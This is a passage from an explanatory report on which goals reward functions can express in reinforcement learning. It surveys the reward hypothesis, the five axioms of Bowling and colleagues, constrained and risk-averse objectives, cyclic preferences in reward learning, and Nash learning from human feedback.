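With any positive α, the robot eventually leaves, so the last two columns drop straight to zero. The discounted value falls gradually, and no other choice of reward can make it drop abruptly. A robot with a very small α will almost certainly still be in the workshop after 100 steps, and the steps after that carry less than 0.003% of the total weight. Its value must therefore be close to that of a robot that never leaves. If all the policies that might leave had the same value, that value would have to equal the value of never leaving.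 A reward machine doesn't help, because it discounts its rewards in the same way.

Whether Alice should want the stricter ranking depends on how long the robot will run. With α = 0.001, the robot has about a 10% chance of leaving within 100 steps and is almost certain to leave within 10,000. For a short run, the discounted ranking arguably better describes what she cares about.

If Bob moves back and forth between the two states, a reward machine can handle the fourth task by recording his last action and rewarding him for choosing a different one. Alice can also use a nonlinear function of the expected total reward. Suppose she gives 1 for each step that agrees with the policy 12 and −1 for each step that doesn't. With γ = 0.9, the expected totals are 10 for 12, −10 for 21 and 0 for both 11 and 22. If she takes absolute values, the two policies she wants, 12 and 21, rank highest.

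The paper acknowledges that some of its positive results depend on technicalities. For example, it proves that a nonlinear function of a single run's total can express any score on whole runs, because the total can encode the entire run. If the possible steps are numbered from 0 to 8, with these numbers as rewards and γ = 0.1, a run that starts with steps 3, 1 and 4 has a total that starts 3.14, and the later digits give the later steps. But an ordinary computer keeps only about sixteen digits, so the total would record only about the first sixteen steps.

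The order also depends on the restriction to memoryless policies. Among these policies, a ranking of occupancy measures can express everything that a reward machine can. This is no longer true if policies can have memory, because two policies can then have the same occupancy measure and still behave differently. For example, when Alice tossed a coin at the start of each run to choose between the action sequences 12 and 21, the occupancy measure was the same as if she had tossed it to choose between 11 and 22. A reward machine that rewards changing actions gives the first mixture a higher expected return.

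The formalisms at the top of the order can express everything that those below them can, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of the top formalisms is tractable to optimise in general. The paper doesn't measure how hard each formalism is to learn from, so Alice can use it to find which formalisms can express her task, but not to choose among them.

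## The reward hypothesis: axioms, objections and replies

Many tasks that Markov rewards can't express look like counterexamples to the reward hypothesis. Whether they refute it depends on what the hypothesis claims, and researchers have read it in at least three ways.

### Goals, intelligence and research priorities

Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis in 2004, as Taha recounts in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*. On its face, the hypothesis is that for any goal an agent might have, there is some reward for which maximising the expected total amounts to pursuing that goal.

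In *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), Sutton and three colleagues at DeepMind also suggest that perception, language, social intelligence and other abilities can all arise in an agent that maximises a single reward in a rich environment. For example, a squirrel that only wants to avoid hunger has to recognise nuts, remember where it hid them and mislead its rivals about the hiding places. Even a reward of 1 for each round pebble it collects might lead a capable agent to study the tides, invent tools or found a company.

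Silver and colleagues warn against confusing the two claims, since either could be true without the other. The pebble collector could become intelligent even if many other goals could not be expressed as rewards. It is also possible that every goal can be expressed as a reward but no learning agent ever becomes good at maximising it. The claims support each other if intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, a definition of John McCarthy's that Sutton repeated in a 2021 interview with AIhub. Bowling and colleagues point out that solving reinforcement learning would then be enough to build AI.

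The third reading is Szepesvári's advice, in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, that researchers should work on single-objective problems first. This could be good advice even if the other two readings were false.

TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) calls the claim about intelligence so vague that it is almost meaningless, and criticises Silver and colleagues for offering assertions instead of specific evidence. Glukhov's *Reward is not enough* (2022) denies that reward maximisation explains knowledge, language or evolution. The best evidence in *Reward is enough* is AlphaZero, a program that learned openings, tactics and endgames from a reward for winning and a penalty for losing. AlphaZero shows that one reward can produce many abilities in a board game. It doesn't help to establish which goals a reward can express, because nobody doubted that a reward could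 express winning at Go.

### A goal as a preference between histories

To test the claim about goals, Bowling and colleagues define Alice's goal as a preference between probability distributions over histories, so she can compare gambles as well as single histories. A *history* is a finite sequence of steps, each consisting of an observation and an action. The goal is defined independently of the environment, which only limits the histories that can occur. It ranks policies indirectly. Alice prefers one policy to another if, for every number of steps beyond some point, she prefers the distribution of histories that it produces.

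This rule can leave two policies unranked. Suppose there is no discounting, one policy earns 1 and −1 in turn, and another earns 0.5 on the first step and nothing afterwards. The first policy is ahead after every odd number of steps and behind after every even number, so neither policy ever pulls ahead for good. (The example is original.)

Bowling and colleagues also let the discount vary, so each step t has a reward r(t) and a discount γ(t) between 0 and 1. A constant discount below 1 gives the usual discounted value, a discount of 1 gives undiscounted totals, and a discount of 0 ends an episode. They prove that some Markov reward and discount of this kind reproduce Alice's preferences if and only if those preferences satisfy five axioms.

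### The five axioms

Suppose Alice has a delivery robot. It can deliver a parcel, do nothing or crash, and she prefers these outcomes in that order.

*Completeness* means that she can compare any two distributions. She may be indifferent between them, but that differs from having no view. If she is indifferent between a late parcel and a scratched one, making the scratch slightly smaller should lead her to prefer the scratched one, whereas it won't help if she has never decided how lateness compares with scratches. Any reward function implies a ranking of the two, even if she has none.

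*Transitivity* means that if she likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then she likes X at least as much as Z.

*Independence* means that mixing each of two options with a third, in the same proportion, doesn't change her preference between them. She prefers a delivery to nothing. Suppose two coin flips both give a crash on tails, but on heads the first gives a delivery and the second gives nothing. She must prefer the first, because the shared result on tails shouldn't affect her choice.

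*Continuity* requires, for example, that some gamble between a delivery and a crash be exactly as good as doing nothing. Alice violates this axiom if she wouldn't accept any risk of a crash, however small, for a delivery.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that a preference satisfies these four axioms exactly when it ranks distributions by the expected value of some utility function u on histories.

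The fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*, is new. It concerns what happens when the same step t comes before two different histories A and B. The step must scale the difference between them by a factor γ(t) that doesn't depend on A or B:

u(tA) − u(tB) = γ(t) (u(A) − u(B))

Bowling and colleagues state this without utilities, as indifference between two gambles. One gives tA with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)) and B otherwise. The other gives tB with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)) and A otherwise. As an invented example, let A be worth 10 and B be worth 4, and let t be a detour that costs 1 and halves the value of whatever follows. Then tA is worth 4, tB is worth 1, and the probabilities are ⅔ and ⅓:

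```
tA or B:   ⅔ × 4 + ⅓ × 4  = 4
tB or A:   ⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × 10 = 4
```

If γ(t) = 1, both gambles are coin tosses. Alice then doesn't mind which of two equally likely histories the detour delays, even if one is much better than the other.

The task of using each action in exactly one of two states violates this axiom. If Bob used action 1 in the left state, Alice wants action 2 in the right state, so the difference between continuing with action 2 and continuing with action 1 is positive. If he used action 2 in the left state, the same difference is negative. The axiom requires both differences to be non-negative multiples of one fixed difference, so they can't have opposite signs.

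### From preferences to a reward

The proof that the axioms are sufficient is short. The first four axioms supply a utility function u, and Alice can set the utility of the empty history to 0. Let r(t) be the utility of the history that consists of step t alone. Putting a history h for A and the empty history for B in the fifth axiom gives

u(th) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

Applying this to each step of h in turn produces the familiar discounted sum.

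Alice can find the numbers by comparing gambles. She can set the reward for a delivery to 1, which only fixes the scale. If doing nothing is worth 0 and she finds it exactly as good as a gamble with a 99% chance of a delivery and a 1% chance of a crash, the reward for a crash must be −99. If waiting itself is worth 0 and she finds a delivery one step later as good as a 90% chance of an immediate one, the discount per step is 0.9.

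Bowling and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that does this for every step. It finds the discount of a step t by comparing t with its repetition, tt, using γ(t) = u(tt)/u(t) − 1. This formula divides by zero when a step has no reward, such as waiting, so Alice has to follow that step with a different one, as in the example.

If a goal satisfies only the first four axioms, a reward still exists, but it isn't Markov. As with the square-root utility, Alice can give Bob a reward equal to the increase in utility at each step, u(ht) − u(h), but computing this reward may require remembering everything that has happened.

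The fifth axiom generalises axioms from earlier work. In 2019, Pitis added three axioms to von Neumann and Morgenstern's four and argued that the discount should depend on the state and action, because a fixed discount can't capture every rational preference. For instance, it might be reasonable to discount the future more over a step that takes an hour than over one that takes a minute.

In 2022 Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh proposed a *memoryless* axiom, under which Alice prefers A to B exactly when she prefers tA to tB. The axiom concerns only which option she prefers, but together with the first four axioms it also constrains how strongly she prefers it. Two utility functions that rank all gambles alike can differ only by a positive factor and a constant, so u(tA) must equal r(t) + γ(t)u(A) for some number r(t) and some positive γ(t).

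The memoryless axiom therefore allows discounts above 1, which Bowling and colleagues exclude. It rules out a discount of 0, which would make all continuations equally good. Bowling and colleagues state that the two axioms are equivalent if the discount can be any non-negative number, but their proof assumes it is positive. A second axiom from Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, *additivity*, corresponds to a discount of 1 at every step.

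### Preferring a lottery to all its prizes

Suppose Alice strictly prefers a 70/30 lottery between A and B to either A or B for certain. By completeness, she likes one of them at least as much as the other, and independence then gives

```
if A ≿ B:   A = 0.3 A + 0.7 A  ≿  0.3 B + 0.7 A
if B ≿ A:   B = 0.7 B + 0.3 B  ≿  0.7 A + 0.3 B
```

where ≿ means "is at least as good as". The right-hand side is the lottery both times, so one of the two actions is at least as good as the lottery, which contradicts her preference. A reward that depends on the whole history doesn't help, because the argument uses only the axioms of expected utility.

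This preference is easily confused with wanting about 70% of Bob's actions in each run to be A, however he achieves it. If Alice wanted that, she could score each run by how far the share of A is from 70%, and her average score would satisfy the first four axioms but not the fifth. A reward that depends on Bob's past choices can express this goal.

The doctor with a single dose of medicine may prefer tossing a coin to giving the dose directly to either patient. A defender of the hypothesis can reply that this describes the outcomes too coarsely. Getting the dose after a fair toss is a different outcome from getting it because the doctor chose, and a reward of 1 for tossing the coin and following the result would express her goal.

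This reply is sensible if the coin toss is an action that the designer can observe. But if Alice can always add whatever explains her choice to the description of the outcome, including the probabilities she used, then no choice could violate independence. The hypothesis would have no counterexamples because it would rule nothing out.

### Averages that depend on what else could happen

Constrained problems violate independence too. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, Alice maximises a main reward while keeping the average of a second reward at 0 or above. Option X is a gamble whose average main and second rewards are (0.5, 0), and option Y gives (1, −1) for certain. She prefers X because Y breaks the constraint. Mixing each option equally with a history worth (0, 1) turns X into (0.25, 0.5) and Y into (0.5, 0). Both mixtures meet the constraint, so she now prefers the one with Y,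 which has the higher main reward.

Their matching example for continuity mistakenly treats the history worth (0, 1) as infeasible. Replacing it with one worth (0, −1) fixes the example. Mixing X with any chance of the new history gives a gamble below the threshold, so no mixture of the two is exactly as good as a feasible gamble worth (0, 0).

Bowling and colleagues argue that these preferences also violate *sequential consistency*, which they think is harder to reject than independence. It requires that if Alice prefers one continuation of a history to another, she still prefers it after learning that the history has occurred. A calculation for this report shows that Szepesvári's two-state example violates this requirement. Before the run, the agent has an 80% chance of starting on the left, and the best plan is to stay there with probability 0.75. Once the agent has started on the left,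 that plan's average second reward is −0.25, which breaks the constraint, so Alice now wants the agent always to stay.

Whether this is irrational depends on why Alice has the constraint. For a single run, it is odd for the best action on the left to depend on what would have happened on the right. If Alice has a thousand agents and a shared budget, the dependence is reasonable, because the agents on the right earn the surplus that those on the left spend. She could then treat the fleet's combined record as one history and score that. The score would satisfy the first four axioms, but not the fifth.

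Aversion to risk causes a similar problem. In another example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between 0 and 1. If Alice scores the agent by its average total minus a large enough multiple of the variance, the agent should choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. They attribute the problem to the fifth axiom and point out that a larger state can fix it.

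That is right about the best policy, but a variance penalty also violates independence. Suppose the penalty is four times the variance. A guaranteed 1 scores 1 and a guaranteed 0 scores 0. After mixing each equally with a guaranteed 0, the first scores 0.5 − 4 × 0.25 = −0.5 and the second still scores 0, so the preference reverses. No reward can reproduce Alice's full ranking, however much history it depends on. By contrast, the square-root utility in the earlier lottery violates only the fifth axiom.

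### Preferences that run in a circle

The usual argument for transitivity is that someone who prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X would pay a little for each exchange and end up with what she started with. This is persuasive for one person's preferences, but rewards often have to represent the preferences of many people.

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, consider three answers to a question, where people prefer each answer to the next by 2 to 1 and prefer the last to the first by the same margin. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the logarithm of the odds should equal the difference in reward. Around the circle, these add up to

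```
from the preferences:   log 2 + log 2 + log 2                 = 2.08
from any reward:        (r₁ − r₂) + (r₂ − r₃) + (r₃ − r₁)    = 0
```

No reward fits all three comparisons. By symmetry, the best fit gives every answer the same reward and predicts a 50/50 split each time.

A circle like this can arise even when each person's preferences are consistent. If one person ranks the answers 1, 2, 3, another ranks them 2, 3, 1 and a third ranks them 3, 1, 2, then a majority prefers 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1. This is Condorcet's paradox, from the eighteenth-century theory of voting.

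Reward models score a response through a list of numerical features, and richer features distinguish more responses. Dong and colleagues prove that the extra loss of any such model, compared with knowing the true proportions, is the sum of two parts. The first comes from treating different responses as the same, and the second from disagreements that no reward can fit. Under mild assumptions, richer features lower the bound on the first part but raise the bound on the second.

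In the example, all the loss belongs to the first part if the features can't distinguish answers 1 and 3, and to the second part if they distinguish all three answers. The smallest possible total, calculated for this report, is about 0.057 per comparison between different answers in both cases. In experiments on synthetic data and three sets of real preferences, Dong and colleagues often found the lowest total loss at an intermediate level of detail.

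*Nash learning from human feedback* (Munos et al., 2023) replaces the single reward with a learned model of the probability that people prefer one answer to another. It then looks for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In the circular example, which has the same structure as rock-paper-scissors, that policy gives each answer with probability one third.

The solution needn't be uniform. Suppose answer 1 beats 2 with probability 0.6, 2 beats 3 with probability 0.7, and 3 beats 1 with probability 0.8. The solution, calculated for this report, is to choose answers 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities ⅓, ½ and ⅙. This stochastic policy is the only solution even though the reward isn't random, because each answer's score depends on the opposing policy. Still, a user sees only one answer, and whichever it is, a majority would have preferred another.

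Interconnects' *Reward is not enough* similarly distinguishes between one person and many. It accepts that some exact reward function probably describes a person's intentions, but doubts that anyone should look for it, because the function may keep changing and small errors could do harm. For a platform with many users, someone must also decide how much weight to give each user's wishes.

### May the reward remember, and must it be one number?

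In *The Reward Hypothesis is False* (2022), Skalse and Abate conclude that their examples of multi-objective, risk-averse and modal tasks disprove the hypothesis. But Sutton's wording doesn't require the reward to be Markov. If the reward may depend on the past, or if the state includes a record of it, risk-averse utilities are no longer counterexamples. Bowling and colleagues allow for this by letting the designer base the reward on her own observations, which can include more than the agent sees.

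Enlarging the state can repair a failure of the fifth axiom, but not a failure of independence, continuity or transitivity, and it gives Bob more to learn. A rule that ranks policies by the lowest of several expected totals violates independence, so Skalse and Abate's conclusion holds for that rule even if the reward can depend on the entire history.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, object to reward being a single number. They accept that scalar reward can produce knowledge, learning and imitation, but argue that most real decisions involve several objectives, such as persuading someone while keeping their trust. They also argue that a weighted sum of objectives can miss good compromises, and that no single number can represent a lexicographic ordering. Both points are correct, and the second is a case where the continuity axiom fails.

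Their biological argument is weaker. They infer that one signal couldn't combine pain and hunger, because pain needs an immediate response while hunger can wait for days. But a single reward can give a large penalty for each second of pain and a small one for each hour of hunger. Combining objectives with different discount rates does cause a problem, but adding a clock to the state solves it.

Vamplew and colleagues also reject Silver and colleagues' view that multi-objective methods solve special cases. They argue that a single reward is the special case, since it is a list of rewards of length one. That is correct, but Alice still needs a rule for ranking lists to choose an action, and if her rule satisfies the five axioms, a single reward can replace it. Bowling and colleagues accordingly note that several rewards are more expressive than one only when the ranking rule violates an axiom.

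A better reason to keep the rewards separate is that Bob can't tell from a total of 5 how much was for speed and how much for safety. When Alice changes the weights, he has to learn again, whereas an agent that saw both numbers can often adapt at once. This argument is about learning, so it would hold even if one number could express every goal.

### Are the axioms requirements of reason?

Another defence is to accept that reward cannot express the counterexamples but deny that they are proper goals. A goal that involves preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, for example, is arguably confused. Bowling and colleagues claim only that the axioms are the conditions under which the hypothesis holds, not that every goal must satisfy them.

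They do answer the objection that psychologists have found people to be irrational, by distinguishing how people behave in pursuit of a goal from how they express the goal. This reply covers people who would correct their mistakes, but not people who understand the independence axiom and still want a coin toss for the medicine.

Szepesvári accepts constraints as stated and concludes that, as a claim about goals, the hypothesis looks limiting unless the problem has no constraints on value. He still defends the advice about research priorities, because his own solution to constrained problems relies mainly on methods for a single reward, with a second process adjusting the weights.

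A further defence of the hypothesis is that its critics state goals in the wrong form. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* lets Alice state her goal as a set or ranking of policies. Bowling and colleagues object that an agent given its goal as a policy only has to carry it out, which requires little intelligence. This objection is fair for goals such as winning at chess, but less convincing for fairness or unpredictability, where Alice cares partly about how Bob chooses.

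### Reward as a notation

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists the reward hypothesis as one of three dogmas that have shaped the field. *The syntax and semantics of goals*, by Abel and Ho, instead approaches the hypothesis by comparing reward to a language. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, just as a string of letters means nothing until someone says what it refers to. A reward function refers to a preference, and two functions that produce the same preference are synonyms.

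Whether two reward functions express the same preferences depends on what Alice compares. Doubling every reward never changes her preferences. Adding 1 to every reward makes no difference if all runs last equally long, but it favours longer runs if some can end early. This is why the reward in Bowling and colleagues' theorem is unique up to multiplication by a positive factor, with no freedom to add a constant.

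A notation for goals is also useful for combining them. Abel and Ho describe a rat that wants a big piece of cheese and a small blue piece to one side of its path. In another situation, it wants the big piece and a small pink piece on the other side. Averaging the two routes might send the rat straight ahead, past both small pieces. If it combines the goals before planning a route, it collects all three pieces.

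On this view, reward is a notation, and the question is which preferences it can express. Other notations, such as logical formulas or programs, may suit other preferences better. The comparison separates the choice of notation from the choice of what a goal means, but it doesn't settle whether the reward hypothesis is true.

### Mathematics and the word "goal"

Some apparent mathematical disagreements come from differences in definitions. Silver and colleagues write that a scalar reward can represent risk-averse utilities, while Skalse and Abate prove that Markov rewards can't represent the usual risk-averse utilities. Both are right, because Silver and colleagues let the reward depend on the whole history. However, Silver and colleagues' claim that a suitably chosen reward can, in principle, encode any behaviour is too strong. It is true of deterministic behaviour, but no fixed reward makes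 a 70/30 random choice between two actions strictly best for an agent that sees the state.

The remaining dispute is mostly about what to call a goal. Bowling and colleagues count only preferences between distributions of histories. By that definition, a requirement that the robot should always be able to return to its workshop isn't a goal, because a history needn't show whether a return was possible. Skalse and Abate count this requirement as a task, and so would many designers.

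Sutton's own notion of a goal is looser than either. Matuschak's *Rich Sutton* summarises a 2016 post in which Sutton holds that a system has a goal when thinking of it that way helps an observer understand its behaviour. If the hypothesis uses "goal" in this sense, it is a claim about which descriptions are useful, and theorems about preferences can limit it but can't prove or refute it.

Alice can leave the word undefined and ask which axiom her task violates, since that determines what she can do about it:

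| What Alice wants | Axiom it violates | What can help |
|---|---|---|
| About 70% A in every run | Temporal γ-indifference | Recording past choices in the state |
| Caution about the total reward | Temporal γ-indifference | Recording the total so far |
| A 70/30 lottery instead of either action | Independence | A revealed draw or a KL term |
| A limit on average cost | Independence and continuity | Multipliers that she draws and reveals, or adjusts |
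| Safety first, with speed only to break ties | Continuity | Comparing the rewards in order instead of adding them |
| To follow a majority that prefers in a circle | Transitivity | Nash learning |
| To leave a trade-off undecided | Completeness | Keeping the rewards separate |
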